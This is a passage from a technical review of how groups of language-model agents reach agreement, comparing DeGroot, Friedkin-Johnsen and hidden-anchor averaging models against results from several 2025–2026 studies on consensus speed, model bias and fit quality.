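*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) compares stated weights with actual speed more directly. Five agents with different jobs, such as security reviewer and cost optimiser, planned an emergency medical app. Each agent stated its preferences as six numbers between 0 and 1, so the experiment needed no grader. On the fully connected network, the prompts suggested a weight of 0.4 on an agent's own proposal and 0.15 on each of the other four. On the ring, they suggested 0.6 on its own proposal and 0.2 on each of its two neighbours' proposals. If agents followed these weights, each round would leave at most 25% of the disagreement on the full network and at most 72% on the ring.

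The next table gives the average share that remained per round, worked out from the first and last disagreement in each run.

| | Everyone reads everyone | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stated in the prompt | 25% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% (9 rounds) | 80% (13 rounds) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% (9 rounds) | 85% (18 rounds) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% (12 rounds) | 82% (17 rounds) |

All three models agreed faster with more links, as averaging predicts. But by these rates the full network was only 1.2 to 2 times as fast as the ring, while the stated weights imply about 4.3 times. Full networks should have needed two or three rounds to get below the team's threshold for agreement, but they needed nine or more. Each cell has only one run, so the differences between models may be chance. The prompts also told agents to protect their core values, which probably slowed agreement. Still, the gap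 between predicted and observed speeds counts against the idea that models simply apply the weights they are given.

It also mattered that the prompts told agents to move toward agreement in every round. In tests without that instruction, disagreement often rose, and some groups used up their token budget before agreeing. Even with it, disagreement in the fully connected GPT group rose after rounds 7 and 9. Another GPT group switched from the full network to the ring once it was close to agreement, and finished in 9 rounds instead of 12. With fixed averaging weights, that switch could only have slowed the group down. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas suggest that too much feedback makes agents overcorrect when only small adjustments are left.

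An operator who trusted the stated weights could set far too small a token budget. Claude's fully connected run used about 12,000 tokens per round. At a rate of 25%, it would have needed two rounds, or about 24,000 tokens. It actually used 108,227 tokens, exceeding its budget of 100,000, and stopped just short of the agreement threshold. Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas calculate that it needed about 120,000 tokens at the measured rate of about 76%, but they could measure that rate only after the run.

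### Larger groups and other tasks

More links usually speed up agreement in much larger groups too, though the largest test used quite a different task. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents playing a naming game. Two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To avoid querying a model each time, the simulation used tables showing how likely each of four language models is to choose each word, given every possible memory.

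For GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, fully connected groups agreed fastest and groups with four neighbours per agent agreed slowest. With four neighbours, QwQ groups took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as fully connected ones, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 the difference almost disappeared. Plain averaging also predicts diminishing returns from adding neighbours. If agents give equal weight to each neighbour and none to themselves, the second eigenvalue of a large random network is about 0.87 with four neighbours, 0.48 with 16 and 0.12 with 256, and a smaller value means faster agreement.

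Llama 3.1 70B was an exception, with the order of the networks completely reversed for three of its eleven word pairs. For the pair "young" and "old", none of the 1,000 fully connected groups of 10,000 agents ever agreed, while every group with four neighbours per agent did. Agreement disappeared when Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each meeting, so it depended on agents meeting the same neighbours repeatedly. DeGroot averaging cannot produce this result, because a fully connected group whose members all give one another some weight always agrees. The network seldom affected which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

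A smaller study adds little evidence for or against plain averaging. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) compared a chain, a star and a mesh of Qwen2.5-7B agents on a 12-step record-updating task. A measure based on the second eigenvalue had a rank correlation of 0.5 with how fast disagreement shrank, which with only three networks means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. The measure predicted that disagreement would shrink slightly faster in the mesh than in the star. It shrank fastest in the star on average, but the mesh's results varied too much between trials to establish which was faster.

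Dhayalkar compared real agents with simulated DeGroot agents that had the same first opinions and the same schedule of who read whom. Each group had 12 agents and lasted eight rounds, and each agent read one other agent's percentage per round. The range of opinions widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of the real groups' rounds, depending on the model, but never in the simulations. Averaging many discussions into a smooth exponential curve can hide such reversals. The DeGroot simulations forecast the next round reasonably well but not the whole discussion. On a false claim, for example, Qwen2.5-3B groups became less confident while the simulated groups became more confident. The choice of network had little effect on the real groups' final opinions.

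When the weights are unknown or unreliable, the speed of agreement can be estimated from earlier discussions. Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, subtract the group's mean opinion in each round, then fit a rule that predicts the next round's disagreement from the current one. The fitted rule's largest eigenvalue replaces the second eigenvalue of W and is used to calculate a deadline for agreement. Across 24 simulated set-ups, groups met the deadline in 96% of cases, typically in about half the time allowed. The simulated agents gave more weight to others with similar opinions, so the method does not need fixed weights. But these agents were lists of numbers updated by a formula, and language-model agents could be harder to forecast because their disagreement sometimes grows.

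## Does adding attachment to the first opinion repair the model?

Plain averaging predicted how fast Gemini groups would agree but not where they would end up. The Friedkin-Johnsen model also pulls each agent back to its first opinion, and with suitable weights it matches finished discussions closely. But when Pokharel and Dantu fitted both models to some discussions and tested them on others, the pull to first opinions did not improve predictions over DeGroot averaging. A pull to some other position clearly improved them for one of the three language models.

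### Fits to finished discussions

The best evidence for the Friedkin-Johnsen model comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, which tested groups of agents on 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool, each with five possible answers. A typical group had six agents, including an attacker that defended a wrong answer. In each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each answer, and these five numbers were its opinion. The weight a on an agent's first opinion is written γ in the paper and can differ between agents. The paper's α is the share of the remaining weight that an agent puts on its own previous opinion.

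The team searched for the weights that brought the model's opinions closest to the recorded ones. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 if the model matches the data exactly and 0 if its squared error equals that of always guessing the average. Average scores ranged from 0.851 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the team fitted the model only to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, scores on those later rounds ranged from 0.766 to 0.968.

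The typical error over all ten rounds was between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on the language model. Yazici and colleagues found an error of 0.32 for DeGroot averaging, but they fixed W before the discussion began, whereas these weights were fitted to the discussion itself. DeGroot averaging with fitted weights might have done nearly as well, but the team didn't try it.

Attachment can hardly have mattered in one discussion shown in the paper. The agents had to pick a tool for sending a text message, and the attacker argued for one called "petFood". An agent that first gave petFood a probability of 0.1 ended at 0.98 or higher. An agent with attachment a to a first opinion of 0.1 cannot exceed 0.1a + (1 − a), so this agent's attachment was at most about 0.02. DeGroot averaging with one committed agent would describe this discussion about as well as the model with attachment.

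Rounds 8 to 10 may also have been easy to forecast. In the petFood discussion, every agent had switched by round 2 and nobody switched back, so copying round 7 would have been nearly right. The team writes that groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, but doesn't report how well copying round 7 would have done.

As in the Gemini experiments, the prompts specified how far agents should move. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift 70–80% of the way toward a peer who gave any reasoning, and the least agreeable to keep their probabilities exactly the same unless a peer proved them wrong. Some of the fit therefore comes from agents following these instructions.

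He and colleagues fitted both averaging models to 20-round discussions about "Noah", scoring the messages with a sentiment classifier trained on tweets. Each group had five copies of one language model, whose first stances ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The attachment in the last column is 1 minus what they call susceptibility.

| Language model | Error left by DeGroot | Error left by Friedkin-Johnsen | Average attachment a |
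|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 | 0.02 |

He and colleagues fitted each model to its own discussions, and only the Friedkin-Johnsen prompts kept an agent's first message in view. The Friedkin-Johnsen model seems to fit worse in every row, which would be impossible on the same transcript because DeGroot averaging is its special case a = 0. The errors therefore can't show whether attachment improves the fit, but fitting both models to the same transcripts would.

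Another group had one agent from each of the five language models. Although the first messages stayed in the prompts, the fit gave four of the five agents an attachment below 0.002. Mistral Large's was 0.14, even though it had shown the least attachment of the five when each model was grouped with copies of itself. By the rule for a single attached agent, the fitted model would eventually bring the whole group very close to Mistral Large's first opinion.

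The estimates of who trusts whom are no steadier. DeepSeek V3 put 76% of its weight on Qwen2.5 in the DeGroot discussion and none in the Friedkin-Johnsen discussion, while Llama 3.3's weight on itself rose from 25% in the first to 69% in the second. Each Friedkin-Johnsen fit estimates 25 free parameters from 95 recorded opinions, and opinions that have converged carry little information about who influenced whom. He et al. warn that other starting stances may give different patterns. I would not use these numbers to decide which model trusts which.

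### Confidence above every starting value

Pokharel and Dantu ran a harder test, in which three copies of a language model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms, choosing among 42 diseases. The copies were arranged in a ring. Each gave probabilities for its top five diseases, then revised them over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. The team ran ten cases three times with each of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, for a total of 90 discussions.

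Neither classical model allows an agent's probability to rise above the highest first opinion in the group. Yet at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above that level in 77% of Llama discussions, 27% of gpt-oss discussions and 23% of Qwen discussions. In one Llama discussion, the probability of the correct answer, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, although no agent had started near 0.93.

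All three language models went more than 0.02 above the starting range in about 75% of discussions. These smaller rises are weaker evidence, because copies of one model often start close together and a little randomness is enough to move one of them outside the range. The rises also had little to do with accuracy. Llama groups ended with the right disease ranked first in 43% of discussions, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

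To explain the climbs, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a "hidden anchor", a position b_i that keeps pulling on it:

change in x_i = α (x_j − x_i) + β_i (b_i − x_i)

Here j is the neighbour that agent i reads, α is the strength of the neighbour's influence, and β_i is the strength of the anchor. This is the own-view model with p = β_i and a = 0, except that every agent has its own b. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60, each has an anchor at 0.95, and β is 0.34, the average estimate for Llama. The agents reach 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five. Under either classical model they would stay at 0.60.

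Nobody observes b directly, so it has to come from the transcript. The difficulty is that β_i and b_i are multiplied together. Pokharel and Dantu get around this by writing γ_i for the product β_i b_i (a different quantity from the γ above):

change in x_i = α (x_j − x_i) − β_i x_i + γ_i

The model is now linear in the unknowns α, β_i and γ_i, so ordinary least squares can find the values that minimize the total squared error over all agents, rounds and diseases. Dividing γ_i by β_i then gives b_i.

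Dividing γ_i by β_i to get b_i is risky when β_i is small. If β is 0.34 and γ is 0.272, b is 0.8, and an error of 0.02 in β changes b only to 0.76 or 0.85. If β is 0.04 and γ is 0.032, b is again 0.8, but the same error changes it to 0.53 or to 1.6, which isn't a valid probability. The team replaces impossible results with the nearest valid list of probabilities. A discussion has only five transitions between rounds, and the 95% confidence interval for β included zero for 46% of Llama agents and 87% of gpt-oss agents.

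The hidden-anchor model is also far more flexible, with 130 adjustable numbers per discussion for three agents and 42 diseases, compared with four for the Friedkin-Johnsen model and one for DeGroot averaging. It fitted the Llama discussions much better (an average R² of 0.86, against 0.30 and 0.12), but a model with so many adjustable numbers would be expected to fit better. The team therefore fitted all three models to two runs of each case and scored their predictions on the remaining run.

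| Average R² on the held-out run | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the anchor won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The Friedkin-Johnsen model never beats DeGroot averaging on new discussions, although it did better on the Llama discussions it was fitted to. Both models leave nearly all of the movement between rounds unexplained, with scores of 0.05 or 0.13.

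The hidden anchor's average score of −0.94 for gpt-oss is mostly due to one case, again COVID, which scored −9.43. Without that case, the average is about 0.00, against 0.14 for DeGroot averaging, so the anchor still does worse, but only slightly in a typical case. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss agents are attached to their own first opinions, yet in their case-by-case results DeGroot averaging came first in seven cases and the Friedkin-Johnsen model in one. The two models were nearly tied throughout, so these data don't show whether gpt-oss agents have any such attachment.

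The Llama result is good evidence that something pulls agents' opinions outside the starting range, but weaker evidence that the pull comes from a fixed inner belief. The experiment had no runs without peers, so Llama might become more confident because it is asked again or because a neighbour agrees with it. The hidden-anchor rule implies that the opinion of an agent on its own should climb toward b at the rate β, which would be easy to check.

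### Opinions are easier to fit than changes

The R² values of 0.98 and 0.04 for the same kind of model are compatible because they measure fit to different quantities. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* measures how well the model fits opinions, while Pokharel and Dantu measure how well it fits changes in opinion from one round to the next. In the following made-up series, two agents disagree strongly and both drift upward.

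| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

A forecast that every opinion will stay the same as in the previous round has an R² of 0.99 for opinions, because its errors are at most 0.06 while the opinions range from 0.09 to 0.93. Its R² for changes is −1.4, worse than guessing the average change every time, because it predicts no change while opinions drift upward. A high R² for opinions can therefore result simply from agents differing from one another and moving slowly.

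The same thing happened in the diagnosis experiment. For Llama's COVID case, one table gives the hidden-anchor model an average held-out R² of 0.99 for opinions and −0.12 for changes. (Another table gives 0.81 for changes in the same case. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is a reason to be careful with the 0.44 average for Llama.)

Scores also depend on which data the weights came from.

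| Test of the Friedkin-Johnsen model | What it scores | Source of the weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, all rounds | Opinions | The same rounds | 0.85 to 0.98 |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, rounds 8–10 | Opinions | Rounds 0–7 of the same discussion | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Pokharel and Dantu, same run | Changes | The same run | 0.30 to 0.37 |
| Pokharel and Dantu, held-out run | Changes | Two other runs of the same case | 0.04 to 0.12 |

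Scoring models on changes in opinion isn't always fairer, because once a group has settled, the remaining changes are mostly noise that no model can predict. An R² near zero for changes could mean that the model is wrong or that there was little to predict. The hidden-anchor model's R² of 0.44 on the Llama runs suggests that those changes were partly predictable and that both classical models missed the pattern. No model predicted much of the change in the gpt-oss runs. Results from different teams would be easier to compare if every model were tested against a no-change forecast on discussions it wasn't fitted to.

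### A first opinion is not always a prior belief

The Friedkin-Johnsen model pulls each agent toward a position that *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* defines in two ways, as the agent's belief before deliberation and as a private prior that may come from training, the system prompt or both. The difference matters because the belief before deliberation is recorded when agents answer once before reading anyone else's answer, while a private prior would have to be estimated.

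If the fit can choose the prior freely, the model is equivalent to the hidden-anchor model. An agent's rise from 0.60 to 0.93 is inconsistent with attachment to its observed first opinion of 0.60, but consistent with attachment to an estimated prior of 0.95. The paper mentions bounds only on "influence parameters", which suggests that the team fixed the priors at the first answers, but it doesn't say so. Anyone reusing the result needs to know whether the priors were fixed, because a good fit with free priors would support Pokharel and Dantu.

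Attachment to the first answer is more plausible in some experiments than in others because their prompts differ. He and colleagues kept the first message in the prompt. In the diagnosis experiment, an agent saw only the symptoms and the previous round's answers from itself and its neighbour. By round 2, its first answer was no longer in the prompt and could influence the agent only through later answers. The symptoms appeared every round, however, and could keep moving the agent toward the diagnosis the model tends to give. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, agents saw their previous answer and a short memory that they rewrote each round. Their system prompt also told them to keep their original answer if they believed it was correct, which may have produced some attachment.

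The tasks also differ in how far apart the agents' opinions start. When an attacker is certain of a wrong answer, or when stances are assigned from strongly negative to strongly positive, the starting range is so wide that agents can hardly leave it. Three copies that answer independently start much closer together, so any shared drift takes them outside their starting range. The Friedkin-Johnsen model could therefore pass in one experiment and fail in the other even if the agents behaved the same way in both.

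### Weights that change with the question

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the Friedkin-Johnsen model can hold for each question, with weights that differ between questions. A mixture of experts is a machine-learning design in which a router decides how much weight to give each expert's answer for each input. In a discussion, the agents determine these weights by persuading one another, without a separate router.

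The team ran groups of five agents for five rounds on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 from BBQ (a test of social bias) and 100 commonsense questions, with every agent reading all the others. The agents were copies of GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models, and in some conditions they had roles such as doctor or careless student. The Friedkin-Johnsen model, fitted separately to each question, had a mean squared error of 0.002, which means a typical error of about 0.045 in a probability. The fitted weights varied widely, and a few agents usually had most of the influence on any one question.

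Some of that variation must be noise. Five agents need 25 free weights, and a commonsense question supplies only 100 independent numbers to fit them to. But noise wouldn't let anyone predict the weights from the agents' first answers, and Bause and colleagues could do so fairly well. They measured an agent's confidence as

1 − (entropy of its probabilities) / (log of the number of options)

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. Confident agents tended to have more influence, especially if they were more confident than the others. A prediction method that used confidence, agreement with the group and a few other measures reached an R² of 0.7 for influence. It also identified whether an agent would be the most influential with an accuracy of 0.9, though always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time in a group of five.

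They also report that stubborn agents had the most influence, but this result follows partly from the formula. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent's share of the final result is proportional to its own attachment, so an agent with a = 0 has no share. If a group adopts one agent's answer, the fit will tend to label that agent stubborn, even if the agent won because it had the best argument.

Most groups agreed despite different first answers. Bause and colleagues call this unexpected under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, because agreement normally requires agents to have little or no attachment to their first opinions. The agreement is consistent with the petFood discussion, the mixed group that discussed Noah, and the near-zero weight on first opinions that Probine and colleagues estimated.

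To test fixed weights, the team searched for the one set of Friedkin-Johnsen weights that gave the most accurate answers over all questions, then compared its accuracy with that of the real groups. Out of 12 combinations of language model and prompt style on each benchmark, the real groups were more accurate in 11 on MMLU-Pro, five on BBQ and one on the commonsense questions, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. So weights that vary with the question seem to help on MMLU-Pro, but not reliably elsewhere. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, and a better test would fit one set of weights to half the questions and check whether it reproduces the discussions on the other half.

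If weights do follow confidence, the group is no longer a fixed linear system and can be more sensitive than one. Bause and colleagues propose a simple router in which each agent's weight is proportional to exp(β × confidence), where β now measures how strongly the group favours confident agents. Suppose β is 5, there are two options, and three agents start at 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4. The group settles at 0.53. If the first agent starts at 0.9 instead, its weight rises from 0.44 to 0.86, and the group settles at 0.83. The group's final opinion rises by 0.3 when the agent's first opinion rises by only 0.2, which can't happen with fixed averaging weights because the group can never move further than the agent did.

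## How strongly does a model's own view pull the group?

A pull toward the model's own view would explain why the Gemini groups leaned against Bitcoin but in favour of veganism. Probine and colleagues estimated the strength of this pull, p, and the position it favours, b, for three small open models. They found the pull strong enough to erase the agents' initial opinions almost completely. Yang (2026) tested newer models in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* and found almost no pull on debatable claims, but often a strong pull on settled facts.

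### Thirty agents on climate, vaccines and gun control

Probine and colleagues ran groups of 30 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-VL 8B or Gemma 3 4B on random networks. Each agent's prompt gave it one of five stances on a statement, from "completely opposed" to "strongly believes". Agents posted one at a time in random order. Before posting, an agent read up to ten posts drawn at random from everything its neighbours had written, and wrote a short justification for itself. For each of the nine combinations of language model and topic, the team fitted weights to 24 discussions and tested the predictions on eight others, each about ten time steps long.

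The study compared eight versions of the averaging model. Four used DeGroot or Friedkin-Johnsen averaging, each with and without homophily, and had no pull toward the language model's own view. Two added that pull to Friedkin-Johnsen averaging, with and without homophily. The last two included the pull but no influence between agents, and one of these also kept each agent's attachment to its first opinion.

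The next table gives the fitted weights from the fullest version. The last column shows how much including the pull reduced the Friedkin-Johnsen model's total error over the discussion in predicting the group's mean opinion.

| | Neighbours | First opinion (a) | Own-view pull (p) | Favoured position (b) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, climate | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 14% |
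| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, climate | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 81% |
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.00 | 0.038 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1, vaccines | 0.04 | 0.035 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 88% |
| Qwen3, climate | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Qwen3, gun control | 0.05 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 66% |
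| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 60% |

The remaining weight, between 0.60 and 0.70, was on the agent's own last opinion. The other factors mattered much less than the pull. Adding attachment to first opinions changed DeGroot averaging's error by less than 1%, and adding homophily to a model that already included the pull changed the error by about 2% at most. The pull again reduced the error by 88% when the team ran Llama's vaccine discussions with 60 agents instead of 30.

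The pull predicted the group's average better than it predicted the variance among members. Including it made predictions of the variance 6% to 21% worse in all nine cases.

In three of the nine cases, a version of the averaging model in which agents ignored one another predicted the mean opinion at least as well as any other version. Even for Gemma on gun control, where neighbours mattered most relative to the pull of the model's own view, leaving them out raised the error by only 4%. The protocol may have contributed to this, because agents read a random mix of old and new posts, while the averaging models assume they respond to their neighbours' current opinions. The fit therefore probably understates social influence.

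Every prompt also reminded the agent of its assigned stance and called it the agent's "stable perspective". Probine and colleagues warn that the fitted weights may depend on this reminder. It should, if anything, strengthen the attachment to first opinions, so weights of 0.04 or less are surprising. But the fit will put too little weight on first opinions if the prompt scores used as starting numbers are a noisy guide to what agents would write.

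### Where the pull leads in the long run

Let m₀ be the weighted mean of the first opinions, with the network weights π as the weights. Multiplying the full rule by π gives

m(t+1) = s m(t) + a m₀ + p b

At rest, m(t+1) and m(t) are the same number m*, so (1 − s) m* = a m₀ + p b. Because s + a + p = 1, the factor 1 − s equals a + p, and

m* = (a m₀ + p b) / (a + p)

The outcome does not depend on the strength of social influence, and it depends on the network only through π. Even a weak pull toward the model's own view decides the outcome if the agents' attachment to their first opinions is much weaker.

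For Gemma on gun control, a = 0.0017, p = 0.1715 and b = 0.4019, with opinions measured from −1 to 1. If every agent starts at −1, the group settles at (−0.0017 + 0.0689)/0.1732 = 0.388, and if every agent starts at +1, it settles at 0.408. Moving all 30 first opinions from one end of the scale to the other therefore shifts the result by only 0.02. Llama on gun control has the largest a in the table, and the same change would move its groups from 0.63 to 0.87. First opinions alone could not bring the long-run mean below zero in any of the nine fits, because a is always smaller than p times b.

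These long-run values are extrapolations from about ten time steps. The Gemma groups keep 83% of their distance from the resting point at each step, so about 15% of the original distance remains after ten steps. At that stage, the same change in first opinions would still move the group's mean by about 0.3. The formula also assumes that p stays constant however long the discussion lasts.

### Starting the same group in different places

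One can test for a pull without fitting weights by starting groups at different means and plotting each group's final mean against its starting mean. According to the formula, the slope is a/(a + p), which is 1 if there is no pull and 0 if there is a pull but no attachment to first opinions. Yang derived this result for groups whose members have equal influence, and paired the slope with a "bias", the average difference between the final and starting means. A bias of zero doesn't rule out a pull, because the bias would also be zero if the model favoured a position in the middle of the starting means.

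The fits by Probine and colleagues imply long-run slopes between 0 and 0.12. But when Yang had groups rate claims from 0 to 100, the slopes on four debatable claims, about remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, were close to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. No bias was larger than 1.5 points. A pull as strong as Gemma 3's on gun control would have lowered the slope to 0.83 after a single step.

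Some of the same models behaved differently on settled facts. When the claim was that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended 46 points below their starting means on average, DeepSeek groups 18 points below and Gemini groups 0.2. For the claim that vaccines are harmful, the drops were 28 points for Claude, 27 for GPT-5.5, 6.5 for DeepSeek and 0.4 for Gemini. Yang counts DeepSeek as averaging faithfully on vaccines, although the confidence interval for its drop excludes zero. Claude's slope on the flat-Earth claim was −0.07, so its groups ended in about the same place wherever they started. When asked alone, Claude gave the claim about 2 out of 100. The starting means averaged 48, so groups that moved all the way to 2 would show a bias of −46, which matches the observed result.

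The correct rating for a false claim is zero, at the end of the scale, so a flat slope has another possible explanation. If agents simply lowered their ratings a little every round, every group would end up at zero, and the slope would be flat even if the model favoured no particular position. Yang therefore repeated the test on percentages further inside the scale. When the correct answer is 71, a group that starts at 15 has to rise to reach it and a group that starts at 90 has to fall, so a steady drift in one direction can't produce both movements.

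| Slope of final mean on starting mean | Water on Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the body (60%) | Oxygen in air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Each slope comes from only three repeats, but the contrast between Qwen and Gemini is too large to be noise. Faithful averaging isn't always desirable, because Gemini groups that start near 15% for the Earth's water stay there, whereas Qwen groups correct themselves.

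Yang uses these results to reinterpret one of the first experiments of this kind. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and opinions and had them exchange tweets in pairs. On a scale from −2 to 2, groups that started with an average opinion of 0 ended at −1.33 when the statement was false and at +0.52 when it was true. Agents that repeatedly reported their opinions without reading anyone else's also moved toward the truth. Chuang and colleagues concluded that the model was inherently biased toward accurate information.

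Yang objects that this conclusion mixes two mechanisms, averaging when claims are debatable and a pull when facts are settled. But all 15 topics in the 2023 experiment had a known answer, which Chuang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Yang tested other claims on newer models and did not reanalyse the original transcripts. The new results are good evidence against extending the 2023 finding to debatable claims or to every language model, but they don't show that the GPT-3.5 groups were averaging.

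The GPT-3.5 groups don't fit a simple pull toward the truth either. When all ten agents started certain that global warming was a hoax, the outcome depended on the wording. The group moved from +2 to −1.3 and rejected the statement when it called warming a hoax, but moved only from −2 to −1.2 and went on denying warming when the statement called it real. If the pull toward the truth were equally strong under both wordings, the two groups would have moved equally far. The agents seem to have found it easier to reject a false statement than to accept a true one.

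### Telling a view from a habit of agreeing

Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, separated a model's preference from its tendency to agree by asking agents about each statement and its negation. A model that prefers Bach to Stravinsky should agree that Bach is the greater composer and disagree that he is not, whereas a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will lean toward "agree" both times.

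Two copies of a language model debated one of 12 topics for five rounds. After each step, the team asked both agents how far they agreed with the statement, from −2 to 2, and kept these questions out of the agents' memory. They then fitted the change in each agent's opinion with four terms:

change in x_i = α (x_j − x_i) + β₁ (±b − x_i) + β₂ (2 − x_i) + β₃ (x_1(0) − x_i)

The first term is the influence of the other agent, j. The second is the topic bias, a pull toward the model's own view, whose sign reverses when the statement is negated. The third is the agreement bias, which always pulls toward +2. The fourth term applies only to the agent that speaks second and pulls it toward the first speaker's opening opinion. The team calls this anchoring, but it differs from Friedkin-Johnsen attachment. The strengths of all four terms fade exponentially over the discussion.

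Topic bias alone explained more of the movement than any other single term for all six language models. The models favoured positions near the scientific consensus on climate and vaccines, and closer to neutral on matters of taste. Agreement bias varied much more between models. It was about as strong as topic bias for Llama-3.1-8B, negative for Qwen2.5-7B, and close to zero for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Anchoring predicted very little.

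These results make the pull that Probine and colleagues measured harder to interpret. All nine of their fitted positions b are positive, meaning they lean toward agreeing with the statement, and Llama's are the highest on climate and gun control. Without negated statements, a habit of agreeing would look like a view on the topic. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, though, because Llama might choose "agree" on a questionnaire without arguing for the statement in its posts.

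Some apparent movement may also predate the discussion. When Brockers and colleagues told Llama to strongly disagree that vaccinations are necessary, it sometimes wrote a disclaimer defending vaccines and then scored 1.99 instead of −2. An experiment that used the assigned stance as the starting point would count this refusal as a large change in stance in the first round.

The fading matters for long-run forecasts. In these dialogues, most of the movement came in the first round or two. If the pull starts at 0.17 and halves every round, and agents have no attachment to their first opinions, the group stops at about 70% of its original distance from b instead of reaching it.

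The best evidence that the pull comes from training is an experiment by Brockers and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change. They made five versions, one for each level of agreement, and the fitted position b moved in line with the messages. For agents told to strongly disagree that climate change matters, b became negative only in the fine-tuned version. The experiment covered one topic and one language model.

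### Why the results conflict

The choice of topic explains part of the disagreement. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) ran groups of 30 agents that exchanged written opinions rather than numbers. They tested eight claims with the same networks, personas and starting attitudes. Over 33 rounds without outside influence, the mean attitude (on a scale from −1 to 1) fell by 0.15 for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. It moved least on contested claims. This agrees with Yang's division between settled and debatable claims.

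Topic can't be the whole explanation, however. Gun control is contested, yet its three fits imply slopes of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.

It is unclear whether newer models are more influenced by other agents. Probine and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Llama 3.1, the oldest of their three models, gave so little weight to its neighbours' opinions. Brockers and colleagues found that the other agent's influence tended to exceed topic bias only for GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the two most capable models they tested. But these two also changed their opinions least, so the result reflects small biases rather than strong social influence. The newer models in Yang's test differ from one another as much as any old and new pair, with Qwen3.7 Max pulled completely to all three percentages and Gemini 3.5 Flash to none.

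Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, compared six language models under identical conditions. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds and filled in a six-question survey after each round. An opinion-dynamics model with a pull toward one common position fitted best only for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Friedkin-Johnsen model fitted best for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a model with a pull toward the extremes fitted best for Claude Sonnet 5. No opinion-dynamics model fitted clearly better than the others for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the topic changed to a four-day working week, the model with the common pull no longer fitted best even for Gemini. These results show no sign that the common pull weakens steadily from older language models to newer ones.

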